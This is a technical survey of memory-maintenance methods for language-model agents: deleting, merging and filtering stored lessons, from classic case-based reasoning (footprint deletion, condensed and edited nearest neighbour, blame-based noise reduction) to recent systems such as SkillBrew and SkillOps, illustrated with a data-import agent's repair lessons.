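Competence stayed at 100% under both footprint policies, but fell to 86% with random deletion and 80% with utility deletion. Choosing cases to delete by their measured value therefore did worse than choosing them at random. The decline began almost as soon as the store was full.

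The initial store contained 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases and 25 support cases in 7 groups. Full competence therefore required at least 27 cases: the 20 pivotal cases and one from each support group. A limit of 75 left more than enough room for these, but random and utility deletion could not distinguish them from other cases. When Smyth and Keane varied the limit between 5 and 95, the footprint policies reached about 90% competence with just over 25 cases, while random and utility deletion reached only about 60%.

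The experiment used one small case base that suited the method well, since 40% of its cases were irreplaceable. The case base also had no spanning cases, so the experiment did not test how the policy handles them at the start. The result shows that utility deletion can destroy competence even when the store has plenty of room, but the size of the loss will depend on how many cases have substitutes.

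### When the store misrepresents future problems

Coverage sets are only as reliable as the sample of problems behind them. Smyth and Keane state that their policies become less effective when the stored cases do not resemble future problems. Assuming that they do is reasonable for a mature store in a stable setting, but a new store is based on too few problems, and a changing environment can make an old sample obsolete.

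Suppose lesson b also handles two-digit years, which no stored problem has required. The coverage sets do not include this ability, so b still looks auxiliary and footprint deletion removes it. Conversely, if the supplier behind lesson d goes out of business, d remains pivotal and footprint deletion keeps it, even though its problem will never return.

The sets also count every stored problem once, regardless of how often it occurs. Yang and Zhu (2001), in *A Case-Addition Policy for Case-Base Maintenance*, instead weight each problem by its frequency. On the earlier figures, losing d would affect one file in 200, while losing a could affect up to one in ten. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, argue more generally that competence and a small case base don't always predict performance well, especially when some problems are much more common than others.

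An agent that learns from repairs has a further source of bias, because its store leaves out tasks that it solved at the first attempt and tasks that it never solved. The agent would estimate coverage better from a random sample of its log of all incoming tasks, and it could add invented variants to represent problems that have not arrived yet.

### Can a language-model agent work from first principles?

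A language-model agent is more like PRODIGY than like the property valuer, because it can attempt a task with an empty store. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5-mini in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Without memory, the agent completed an average of 86 out of 100 tasks over two runs. With unlimited memory it completed 97.5, and with only the 50 most recent episodes it completed 96. In one of the runs, it also completed 96 when episodes were deleted at random to keep only 50.

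Memory also made the agent faster. On 50 new tasks, the agent completed 39 without memory and took an average of 21 steps. With unlimited memory, it completed 47 and took about 11. The model could complete most of the tasks without memory, so on those tasks the stored episodes could only make it faster. ALFWorld also repeats a few types of task, so many episodes probably helped with the same problems, which would explain why random deletion did so little damage.

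However, the model is much less reliable than the exhaustive search that Smyth and Keane assumed. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, questions that required it to link several facts. Its accuracy was 0.63 with two links, 0.31 with three and 0.19 with four. A stored and verified result replaces the whole chain with one step, which avoids errors as well as saving time. For this kind of agent, a lesson that looks like a shortcut can therefore also extend competence. On a stream of questions whose underlying facts sometimes changed, such results raised the model's accuracy from 0.379 to 0.648.

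An agent cannot derive some information from general knowledge. If a customer once mentioned a private naming convention, the agent needs the record of that remark unless it can ask again. Jia and colleagues designed questions with this property, and removing the crucial turn of the conversation almost always produced a wrong answer. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) reports that a system that pruned memories involved in failures removed 43% of its store on one long conversation and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The paper attributes the loss to the mistaken assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused the failure, when the question may just have been hard.

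Lessons from repairs usually fall between these extremes, because the agent can rediscover them by experiment but may not do so in time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents had no assigned task and kept notes in text files. The researchers then gave them specific goals and one hour to reach each. In some tests, they erased every mention of one technique from an agent's notes.

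The island had twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. Almost all the agents had found that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. When Cloos and colleagues erased this discovery from one agent's notes, the number of towers it built in an hour fell from an average of six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. They had removed every note on the technique, so no duplicate could hide the effect, as one can in leave-one-out replay. The lesson was close to pivotal for that goal, but not strictly pivotal, because two of thirteen agents with no experience of the island also built more than two towers within the hour.

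Another agent had learned a different technique, throwing a block in mid-jump. Erasing that lesson raised its time to land a block on the highest peak from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The agent could still reach the goal, so the lesson mainly made it faster. Without the lesson, it also placed more objects on the peak, perhaps because it went back to a slower but more reliable method. These tests covered three selected agents and five runs per goal, but they show that the same lesson can be essential for one task, useful but not necessary for another, and harmful for a third.

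An agent also needs a sign that something has gone wrong before it can rediscover a lesson. If the supplier's second header loads as an ordinary row of text and no test fails, the data-import agent will never look for the repair that lesson d describes, no matter how capable the model is.

### Coverage for a model that often succeeds unaided

The original definitions work for such an agent if we treat the model as one more case, θ, that is always in the store. This case covers the tasks that the agent solves without memory. Since a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, coverage also needs a threshold. A lesson covers a task if the agent succeeds at least, say, 80% of the time with that lesson, and θ covers the task if the agent succeeds at least that often without memory.

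Suppose that the model alone repairs decimal commas in nine files out of ten, day-first dates in six and repeated headers in one. With a threshold of 80%, θ covers the problems of e and f, along with many tasks for which the store has no lesson. Both currency lessons are therefore auxiliary, and the agent could delete them. Lessons a and d remain pivotal. The agent's owner sets the threshold according to how much failure they will tolerate. At 50%, a would become auxiliary too, and only d would remain pivotal.

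Retrieving a lesson can also turn a success into a failure, which the 1995 definitions do not allow for. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent summaries of earlier bug fixes and, when it struggled, more detailed records. They ran 99 repair tasks three times with this memory and three times without. Of the 297 pairs of runs, 20 succeeded only with memory and 12 succeeded only without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the counts suggest that an average gain can hide losses on individual tasks. Some of the 32 pairs with different outcomes will also reflect ordinary variation between runs, so an agent would have to repeat each task several times before it could count the task as one the lesson covers.

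Coverage also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models, the summaries improved the three weaker models' results by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Both stronger models did worse with every form of memory tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to as low as 39.4%. Each figure comes from a single run of the 99 tasks, so the pattern is more informative than the exact sizes of the changes. Replacing the model changes θ, so an agent that upgrades its model should recompute its categories. A lesson that was pivotal for the old model may be unnecessary or even harmful for the new one.

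Yang and Zhu note that finding the coverage sets takes time proportional to the square of the number of cases. Six lessons require 30 tests of whether one lesson solves another's problem, and a hundred lessons require 9,900. The property valuer could do each test with a quick calculation, but a language-model agent has to run the whole task, preferably several times.

### Deletion rules in current agents

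As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of footprint deletion on a language-model agent. Stocker cites the 1995 paper when introducing the data-science agent with stored code, but that agent controls its store with a five-part quality filter and a check for near-duplicates. Reddy compared deletion at random, by age, by recent use, by frequency of use and by a weighted score of features such as success and redundancy. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, compared keeping the most recent, most similar, most useful or randomly selected records. None of these rules depends on whether another lesson could solve the same problem.

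Deletion rules based on recent use are particularly dangerous for rare lessons. The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill that goes unselected for five consecutive iterations. If the data-import agent applied this rule with one file per iteration, lesson d would have a 97.5% chance of going unused for the first five files (0.995⁵). Even lesson a, which applies to one file in ten, would have a 59% chance. A longer log helps only gradually, since d still has a 61% chance of going unused over 100 files. Jia and colleagues lost almost nothing by deleting unretrieved entries, but they measured the loss on the same kind of questions that had produced the retrieval log, so their result does not guarantee the same for an agent facing a rare problem.

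A useful trial would compare deletion by footprint, by utility and at random, with the same store size and on tasks that include rare types the model usually fails without memory. ALFWorld would be a poor choice for a capable model because random deletion already left Reddy's agent at 96 out of 100 tasks, so a better rule could gain at most four.

Until such a trial exists, an agent can avoid most of the danger by making deletion reversible. The swamping that worried Smyth and Keane comes from searching and reading lessons, while an inactive text file takes up almost no disk space. Some agents already separate retirement from erasure. *Selm* (2026) describes a "graveyard" for skills whose utility falls below a threshold, although its rules prevent a retired skill from returning under the same identity. The system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*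 (2026), which also trains the model's weights, retires skills that the model no longer needs and can generate them again if the failures return. The data-import agent could move lesson d to an archive and search that archive only after a failure that its active lessons do not resolve. It would then check d against a few difficult files instead of all of them, and could still use the repair when the supplier's next file caused a visible error.

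## Redundancy: choosing a set of lessons instead of judging each alone

Lessons e and f in the data-import store contain the same currency repair, so the agent can delete either one but not both. A fixed score for each lesson can't represent this, because the value of e depends on whether f is in the store. The agent therefore has to choose a set of lessons. There are far too many sets to try them all, so practical methods build or edit one set step by step.

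Redundant lessons take up retrieval slots and make the right lesson harder to pick out. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied synthetic libraries of skills, which are lessons written as reusable instructions or code. With two OpenAI models, performance fell sharply once a library held more than about 50 to 100 skills. The paper recommends merging near-duplicates or making them more distinct.

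### Condensed nearest neighbour

The oldest method comes from classification, where a program labels a new item by finding the most similar stored examples. Cummins (2013), in *Combining and Choosing Case Base Maintenance Algorithms*, traces it to Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule of 1968. The program starts with an empty store and goes through the examples one at a time, adding only those the store would label wrongly. Each addition can change how the store labels earlier examples, so the program goes through them again until a full pass adds nothing.

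For lessons, the test is whether the new store can already solve the lesson's problem. Suppose the agent goes through its six lessons in the order c, b, a, d, e, f. It keeps c because the store is empty, and it keeps b, a, d and e because the store cannot yet solve their problems when it reaches them. It drops f because e can solve f's problem. In the order a, d, e, f, b, c, it keeps only a, d and e. Both stores solve all six problems, but the first has five lessons and the second has three.

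Cummins also notes that the method is sensitive to noise. It usually stores a wrong example because the examples around it predict a different label. It then has to store more of the correct examples nearby, so a single error makes the store larger as well as less accurate.

### Relative coverage

Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, describe a measure that can supply a better order. Each stored problem is worth one point, which the lessons that can solve it share equally. A lesson's relative coverage is the sum of its shares:

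RC(c) = Σ 1 / |Reachable(c′)|, over all c′ in Coverage(c)

Only lesson a can solve a's problem, so it gets the whole point for that problem. Lesson a shares the point for b's problem with b, and the point for c's problem with b and c.

| Lesson | Shares | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a, dates in any file | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 1.83 |
| b, dates in invoices | 1/2 + 1/3 | 0.83 |
| c, dates from one office | 1/3 | 0.33 |
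| d, repeated header | 1 | 1.00 |
| e, decimal commas | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1.00 |
| f, decimal commas | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1.00 |

The scores add up to 6, one point for each problem. If the agent applies condensed nearest neighbour from the highest score down, it keeps a, d and one of the currency lessons, say e.

The scores can set the order in which an agent adds lessons to a store, but they are a poor guide to which lessons it should delete. Lessons d, e and f all score 1, although d is irreplaceable and e and f are copies of each other. An agent that deleted the lowest-scoring lessons first would remove c and b, and might then remove d.

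A lesson's score also depends on which other lessons are in the store. Once only a, d and e remain, a scores 3 because no other lesson solves its three problems, while e scores 2 and d scores 1. Their original scores add up to only 3.83, even though the three lessons still solve all six problems. Smyth and McKenna estimate a case base's competence by summing the relative coverage of its footprint cases, so that estimate can be too low if the scores were calculated with the redundant cases included.

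Cummins describes a more cautious algorithm, by Delany and Cunningham, that reverses the order. It first adds the cases that solve the fewest others, in the hope of losing less accuracy. It would keep five of the six lessons. Cummins compared five maintenance algorithms on 25 classification datasets and found that none worked well on all 25.

Each new lesson changes these sets, and the standard update compares it with every stored lesson. Smyth and McKenna's shortcut first finds the most similar footprint cases, then tests the new case only against cases related to those. In a case base of 1,400 package holidays, this required about a fifth as many comparisons. They judged whether one case could solve another with a simple similarity threshold. The shortcut would save far more work for a language-model agent that has to run a task for each test, but the agent would miss any relationship with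 lessons it didn't check.

### Greedy addition

In *Remembering to Add*, Zhu and Yang (1999) start with an empty store and repeatedly add the case that solves the most problems the store cannot yet solve, recalculating the benefit of every case after each addition. With the six lessons, this method first adds lesson a, which solves three problems, then e or f, which solves two more, and then d, which solves one more. The remaining lessons would solve no new problems.

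This greedy method can miss the best set. Suppose there are six problems and room for two lessons. One lesson solves problems 1 to 4, another solves 1, 2 and 5, and a third solves 3, 4 and 6. The program takes the first lesson because it solves the most problems. Either remaining lesson then adds only one more, for a total of five. The second and third lessons together would have solved all six.

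Finding the best set of a given size is NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast on every large store. However, Yang and Zhu prove that greedy addition always reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best set of the same size. A short argument shows where the number comes from. Suppose the best set has k lessons and solves B problems. At every step, those k lessons could together close the gap between B and what the store already solves. At least one of them would therefore close 1/k of the gap, and the program picks a lesson that adds at least as much. Each addition leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k additions:

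greedy coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × B

The guaranteed share is 75% for two lessons and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows. The same argument holds if common problems count for more than rare ones. Smyth and Keane's deletion policy has no such guarantee.

Yang and Zhu also consider how large the store should be. If the benefit of each new case falls linearly, keeping a fraction R of the cases covers at least R(2 − R) of the problems, so half the cases would cover at least 75%. Yang and Zhu write that about 15% of the cases can cover half the problems, but their formula gives only 28% coverage for 15% of the cases, and reaching half takes about 29%. An agent can avoid relying on the assumed linear decline by recording the actual benefit of each lesson it adds and stopping when that benefit is too small to justify storing another.

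The guarantee depends on two assumptions that can fail for a language-model agent. The first is that adding a lesson never makes the agent fail a task it could already do, which was not true of the coding agent that Chen and colleagues tested. The second is that a single lesson is enough to solve each problem. If the supplier behind lesson d starts writing the day before the month, its files will need both a and d. Neither lesson is enough alone, so the program calculates no benefit for those files from adding either one.

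### Adaptation cost and common problems

An agent that stores only a, d and e can solve every problem, but it may be slower than one with the full store. Lesson b might contain code that is ready to run on invoices, while the agent has to adapt the general rule in lesson a each time. If most files with date problems are invoices, deleting b wastes a lot of time.

Leake and Wilson show that this can happen even when two stores have the same size and competence. In their example, cases A and C together cover the same range of problems as cases B and C. Greedy addition chooses A because A covers more on its own. But if most problems lie closer to B, the store with B and C needs less adaptation.

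Their measure, relative performance, compares the cost of adapting a case with the cost of adapting the worst alternative:

RP(c) = Σ [1 − cost(c, c′) / highest cost among the other cases that solve c′], over all c′ in Coverage(c)

If repairing an invoice takes 10 seconds with b and 40 with a, b's score for that problem is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The formula gives no value for a problem that only one lesson can solve, so an agent would need a separate rule to protect lesson d.

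Leake and Wilson tested the measure on a simulated transport network, where a planner adapted stored routes to new trips. They used condensed nearest neighbour to reduce a set of 1,000 routes, processing the routes in different orders. Ordering by relative coverage left 204 routes, with an average adaptation effort of 3.19. Ordering by relative performance left 39% more routes (284) but reduced the average effort by 10%, to 2.87.

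In a second experiment, 95% of trips were in one or two of the network's three cities, and both measures had to produce stores of the same size. Relative performance led to less adaptation than relative coverage in all but one test. But Leake and Wilson had weighted only relative performance towards busy cities, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from accounting for adaptation effort.

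*Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (Wilson and Leake, 2001) points out that the right balance also depends on whether the system can recover what it deletes. An agent that archives lessons instead of erasing them can therefore choose its active lessons mainly for speed on common files.

### How SkillBrew edits a store

*SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a language-model agent's lessons as a whole set. It scores the stored lessons together on utility, diversity and coverage. Each lesson has a title, a strategy and a description of when to use it. The agent retrieves up to three lessons per task and leaves a slot empty if no remaining lesson is similar enough.

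SkillBrew computes utility from leave-one-out replay. It adds up the credit of every retrieved lesson across a set of tasks, then divides by the number of tasks for which the agent retrieved anything. A store with e alone gets credit whenever the currency repair turns a failure into a success. A store with both e and f gets no credit for the repair, because replay gives duplicates none, and a store without the repair gets none either. Unlike the agent's success rate, the utility score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that always makes this repair from one that never does.

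Diversity is the volume that the lessons' embeddings span. If each embedding is an arrow of length 1, arrows that point in different directions span a large volume, and arrows that nearly coincide span almost none. SkillBrew puts the cosines between all n lessons in a table G and calculates

diversity = det(G + εI)^(1/n)

Here det is the determinant, which for G alone equals the square of the volume, and εI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. For two lessons with cosine s, the result is about √(1 − s²), which is 0.98 when s is 0.2 and 0.31 when s is 0.95. A store with e alone therefore scores higher on both diversity and utility than a store with e and f. But embeddings reflect subject and wording, so "read the day first" and "read the month first" may look like duplicates even though they are opposite repairs.

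Coverage is the average share of retrieval slots that the agent fills, multiplied by the share of lessons that it retrieves at least once. Suppose the data-import agent tests its store on 200 files. There is a 37% chance that none of them comes from the supplier behind lesson d. If that happens, and the agent fills 2.4 of its three slots on average and retrieves each of the other five lessons at least once, coverage is 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67. Deleting d raises it to 0.8.

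The same deletion lowers coverage from six problems to five under Smyth and Keane's definition, which counts the problems that the stored lessons can solve. SkillBrew's measure counts how often the agent retrieves lessons, whether or not they help. Keeping both e and f can raise SkillBrew's coverage, because the two copies fill two slots.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) uses a measure closer to the original meaning. A language model reads the task and all the retrieved skills, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the skills cover the task together. This rating can credit a and d as a pair when a file needs both. It is still a prediction, because the model does not run the task.

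SkillBrew starts with lessons drawn from runs without a store, then edits them over ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempts one set of tasks, and GPT-5.4 proposes changes:

1. It writes new lessons from failures where the agent had retrieved nothing, using successful runs as models.
2. It reads the replays for each existing lesson and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. Its instructions favour rewriting, since SkillBrew cannot restore a removed lesson.
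3. It combines these edits into several candidate stores.

SkillBrew then tests the candidates and the current store on a separate set of tasks, to guard against edits that help only with the failures that prompted them. It discards any store if another does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Of the rest, it considers only those within 0.03 of the highest utility and chooses among them by diversity and coverage, keeping the current store if it wins.

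### SkillBrew's results

The main experiment used a small frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The final ALFWorld test used tasks that played no part in the editing. On WebShop, the simulated online store, a purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement.

| Setup | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Addition only | 47.0 | 26.4 |
| Addition and removal | 48.3 | 34.5 |
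| Addition and rewriting | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| All edits, chosen by utility alone | 45.8 | 28.4 |
| All edits, chosen by utility and diversity | 51.4 | 36.5 |
| All edits, chosen by utility and coverage | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| All edits and all three measures | 59.0 | 38.4 |

On ALFWorld, choosing lessons by utility alone did no better than only adding lessons. One reason may be that this method misses duplicates, though the experiment did not test that. Rewriting faulty lessons helped more than removing them because, according to Hu and colleagues, most contained something worth saving. One early lesson was to visit an object's destination before searching for the object. After several rewrites, the lesson was to take the object first if it was already in view. Repeated rewriting can also do damage, but in this experiment the store was better after ten rounds.

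Part of the large gain over having no store probably comes from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that wrote the lessons. Comparisons between versions of SkillBrew are fairer in this respect, but there are only 134 test tasks, each worth about 0.75 percentage points, so chance could explain the 5.5-point gap between the full system and the version without removal.

The result for addition only also needs caution because all its figures are identical to those of Voyager, a separate baseline system that also only adds skills. The row may therefore repeat Voyager's result, in which case it does not isolate the effect of SkillBrew's other edits. Two further rows in the table share the same WebShop success rate (37.6%) and the same average WebShop score.

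Other models benefited too. GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 46.4% to 88.1% with a store that SkillBrew had edited for it, and to 78.4% with one edited for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Most of the benefit carried over, but the best set of lessons still depended on the model.

The replays take a lot of compute. Testing five candidate stores on 100 tasks, with three retrieved lessons per task, would take 2,000 runs. SkillBrew saves results and reuses them when a later test is identical. From the second round onwards, saved results covered more than 60% of lookups. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the compute required may still be a problem at larger scales, and that the method assumes the mix of tasks stays fairly stable.

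### SkillOps: maintenance by rules

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) checks a skill library with fixed rules instead of replays. Each skill has a contract that lists when to use it, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. SkillOps uses these contracts and past logs to look for five problems: low success, duplication, incompatible inputs and outputs, frequent failure and missing checks. It can then merge, repair or retire a skill, add a check, or add a converter between two incompatible skills.

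To find duplicates, SkillOps computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the text of each skill. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the program does not have to compare every pair. But this method would miss lessons e and f, which describe the same repair in different words. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss such redundancy.

The retirement rule is safer than deletion by utility alone, because it removes a skill only if the skill has low utility and a duplicate exists. It would keep lesson d, which has no duplicate, however rarely the agent used it. The rule is a crude version of Smyth and Keane's rule for support cases, because it checks for identical text instead of testing what each lesson can solve.

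A full maintenance pass over 2,000 skills took less than a second of computation, plus at most nine calls to a language model that cost about a quarter of a cent. Song and colleagues tested seven existing agents with the original library of 200 skills and then with the maintained one. The gains ranged from zero to 2.9 percentage points. The agent that gained the most combined keyword and embedding retrieval, and its score rose from 38.2% to 41.1%. A breakdown of the 200-skill library lists no added duplicates, so there may have been few skills for the merging rule to combine.

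As a complete agent with its own planner, SkillOps scored 79.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from maintenance. SkillOps scored 71.9% without library maintenance, which suggests that maintenance accounts for most of the lead. But SkillOps also had structured details of each task, and when a language-model planner received the same details in a follow-up test, it scored 79.5% too. When neither had those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner scored 70.8%. These figures are not comparable with SkillBrew's because Song and colleagues checked whether a written plan exactly matched the reference plan, whereas SkillBrew's agent had to complete the task in the simulation.

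Tests that disabled one maintenance action at a time make the results harder to interpret. With only merging disabled, the score was again 71.9%. With only repair disabled, it fell to 55.9%, so removing one part of the maintenance appeared to do more harm than removing all of it.

### Avoiding duplicates at retrieval

An agent can also leave duplicates in the store and avoid retrieving them together. *Beyond Top-k Skill Retrieval* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a set of skills that are relevant to the request but different from one another. Like SkillBrew, it uses a determinant to measure diversity. Skills relevant to the same request will resemble each other somewhat, so the method reduces the penalty for similarity that comes from shared relevance. On a skill-retrieval benchmark, it found more of the required skills than a strong method that ranked each skill separately, and the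 gains were larger when a request needed several skills.

This approach does not shrink the store, but a mistake affects only one task, whereas a mistaken deletion affects every later task that needs the lesson. When a file has both decimal commas and a repeated header, the data-import agent could retrieve lesson e, leave f in the store and use the free slot for d.

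## Noise: telling a wrong lesson from a rare exception

Methods for removing redundancy assume that the stored lessons are correct. Suppose the data-import agent also has a seventh lesson, g, which it wrote after a file failed to load because the database rejected negative amounts. The agent repaired the script by removing the minus signs. The test for that file checked only that it loaded, so the repair passed even though it turns every refund into a charge. No other lesson makes the file load, so g counts as pivotal, and footprint deletion protects it as it does lesson d.

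A stored case is noise if it is wrong, or if it causes wrong answers when the system retrieves it. Segata, Blanzieri and colleagues (2008), in *Noise Reduction for Instance-Based Learning with a Local Maximal Margin Approach*, distinguish several sources of trouble, which correspond to three kinds of faulty or misleading lesson:

- The solution is wrong, as in lesson g. The agent should delete the lesson or redo the repair.
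- The description of the problem is wrong. If the agent had filed lesson a under American suppliers, the repair would still be right, but the agent would retrieve it for the wrong files. It should correct the description and keep the repair.
- The case is correct but unusual, and it misleads the system about similar problems. Lesson d does this if the agent retrieves it for a file that repeats a line on purpose. Segata and colleagues do not strictly count such cases as noise, although they can lower accuracy.

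Contradictory cases have the same description but different solutions. For example, two files can both contain the date 03/04/2026, with the day first in one and the month first in the other. Both solutions are then correct, but the description is incomplete because it leaves out the country.

### Edited nearest neighbour

The classical filters come from classification, where every case has a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". D. L. Wilson's edited nearest neighbour rule (ENN) of 1972 compares each label with those of similar cases. Cummins describes the procedure:

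1. For each case, find the k most similar other cases, usually three.
2. Take the label that most of them share.
3. Delete the case if its own label is different.

Deleting a case changes the neighbourhood of the cases that remain, so a case kept in one pass may be deleted in the next. Tomek's repeated version, RENN, therefore repeats ENN until a pass deletes nothing.

To apply ENN to the six original lessons, the agent could use the type of repair (date, header or currency) as the label. Lessons a, b and c stay in the store because they share a label and are neighbours. Lessons e and f each have only one neighbour with the same label, so ENN removes them by two votes to one if their other two neighbours are date lessons. Weighting the votes by similarity can prevent this. If e has a similarity of 0.9 to f and 0.3 to each of the two date lessons, the vote is 0.9 for currency and 0.6 for date,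 so e stays. No weighting can keep d, because no other lesson has its label.

ENN works well when wrong labels are scattered among many correct ones. Segata and colleagues tested RENN on artificial points arranged like a checkerboard, where each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. Filtering raised the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest case from 78.06% to 84.75%. But RENN deleted 17.7% of the cases, and even if those included every mislabeled case, more than two fifths of them were labeled correctly.

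Filtering does the most harm to rare types of case. In another artificial dataset, Segata and colleagues surrounded a dense class with a sparse one, spacing the outer points three times as far apart in each direction. The data contained no errors, yet RENN removed almost all the outer points closest to the dense class. They also removed three quarters of the smaller class from each of two real datasets on which RENN had done no harm. RENN then lowered accuracy from 96.12% to 94.24% on one and from 88.23% to 86.98% on the other.

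Their own filter replaces the vote with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between the two classes in each case's neighbourhood. The filter deletes a case that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. On the dense and sparse classes, it wrongly removed only three points. But Segata and colleagues note that the method behaves like a majority vote when one class dominates a neighbourhood, so it would probably also delete a lone exception such as d.

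### Blame-based noise reduction

Sarah Jane Delany and Pádraig Cunningham developed a different noise filter for spam detection, called blame-based noise reduction (BBNR). It looks for the stored examples that cause errors. Some spam closely resembles legitimate mail, so an example can have the right label and still make the system misjudge other messages.

The program first labels every stored case using the others. It then builds two sets for each case c. The coverage set, in this setting, contains the cases that the store labels correctly with c as a neighbour of the same label. The liability set contains the cases that the store labels wrongly with c as a neighbour of a different label:

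Liability(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c helps to mislabel c′}

Delany later added the dissimilarity set, which reverses the relationship:

Dissimilarity(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ helps to mislabel c}

BBNR itself uses only coverage and liability:

1. Sort the cases by the size of their liability sets, largest first. If there is a tie, put the case with the smaller coverage set first.
2. Temporarily remove the first case and use the remaining store to label every case in its coverage set.
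3. If any of those labels is now wrong, restore the case. Otherwise, delete it.
4. Repeat for every case with a liability set.

Cummins gives a small example in which BBNR and RENN disagree. Three cases share a label and the fourth has a different one, as with lessons a, b, c and d. RENN deletes d, but BBNR keeps it because the store labels the other three correctly, which leaves d with no liability set. Lessons a, b and c each help to mislabel d, so each has d in its liability set.

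Suppose BBNR examines a first. The store still labels b and c correctly without it, so BBNR deletes a. BBNR then tries removing b, which leaves only c and d. In Cummins's layout, a lies closer to d than to c, so the store would label a wrongly, and BBNR restores b. It keeps c for the same reason. The rare repair survives, but the agent has lost its general date repair and kept two narrow versions, because the label "date" doesn't show that a works on more files. The deletion also doesn't correct the error that prompted it, since b and c still outvote d.

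*The Good, the Bad and the Incorrectly Classified* (Delany, 2009) combines the two approaches by giving each case a profile. The profile records whether the store labels the case correctly, whether the case helps to label others correctly, and whether it helps to mislabel them. According to Cummins, accuracy improved consistently when Delany deleted cases that the store mislabelled and that also helped to mislabel others. Delany, Segata and Mac Namee also found this simple rule effective in *Profiling instances in noise reduction* (2012).

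In the four-lesson example, the rule deletes nothing. The store mislabels d, but d causes no errors. Lessons a, b and c all contribute to an error, but they have the right labels. The rule would delete g only if g had also helped to mislabel another stored case. If the store contains no other file with refunds, g may look as harmless as d.

### Spam and other datasets

Cummins tested BBNR on five collections of 1,000 emails, using 60% of each collection as the store and 20% for testing. He repeated the test with ten random splits. Without deletion, accuracy averaged about 95.6%. BBNR deleted 5.84% of the stored emails and raised accuracy to 96.16%. Its error rate was the lowest of the 307 maintenance procedures compared.

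Segata and colleagues, who include Delany and Cunningham, also used five spam datasets. BBNR left accuracy unchanged on four and lowered it by 0.4 percentage points on the fifth, whereas RENN lowered it by 1.6 to 3.6 points on four of the five. They suspect that these datasets contained little noise to remove. They note that BBNR improved accuracy in Delany and Cunningham's original 2004 experiments, where there was more noise.

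Outside spam filtering, the results conflict. In *Blame-Based Noise Reduction*, Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham (2005) found that BBNR generally beat RENN on a wide range of datasets, although both were far from perfect at removing artificial noise. In the later comparison by Segata and colleagues, BBNR lowered single-neighbour accuracy on five of 13 datasets and raised it on three. On Australian credit applications, it deleted 63.4% of the cases, and accuracy fell from 82.66% to 64.74%. RENN raised accuracy on eight of 15 datasets, but its overall gain was not statistically significant. Segata and colleagues chose the number of neighbours separately for each dataset, which they think helped RENN.

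Cummins used three neighbours throughout and obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Data | No filter | RENN | BBNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 datasets | 80.30 | 77.60 | 80.06 |
| Breathalyser | 71.60 | 68.80 | 71.60 |
| Lenses | 72.50 | 52.50 | 60.00 |

Each filter deleted about 23% of the cases on average. The breathalyser readings came from Dublin pubs and are very noisy, yet neither filter improved the results. The Lenses data contains no noise, but RENN deleted 36% of the stored cases and BBNR 41%. Lenses has only 24 cases, so each split tested four or five, and the exact size of the fall in results means little. Still, a filter can label many cases as noise when the data has none. An agent should therefore treat the filter's output as a list of lessons to check.

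### Evidence that can separate an error from an exception

All these methods treat lessons d and g alike. Each lesson contains the only repair of its kind, so the competence view protects both and a neighbour vote deletes both. Blame keeps both until one causes an error that the program can observe. The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the agent deletes d, it may lose the header repair for good, which is the kind of gradual, irreversible loss of competence that Smyth and Keane warned about. If it keeps g, it will record refunds as charges.

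The most direct way to tell a wrong lesson from a rare exception is to rerun the repair. The agent loads the supplier's original file into a test database and compares every row with the file. The rows match with lesson d, but lesson g turns a €50 refund into a €50 charge, so the total is €100 too high. This check requires the original file and a stricter test than the one the repair first passed. The agent can also try both lessons on other suppliers' files. Lesson d should change nothing in a file with a single header, while lesson g will damage any file with refunds.

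When a rerun is impossible, the agent can wait for evidence from later use. This is slow for rare lessons. Lesson d applies to one file in 200, so ten uses would take about 2,000 files. A failure after a lesson is retrieved doesn't prove that the lesson caused it, as the losses in *Let Them Sleep* showed. A deletion test like the one Jia and colleagues used gives better evidence of whether the lesson was responsible.

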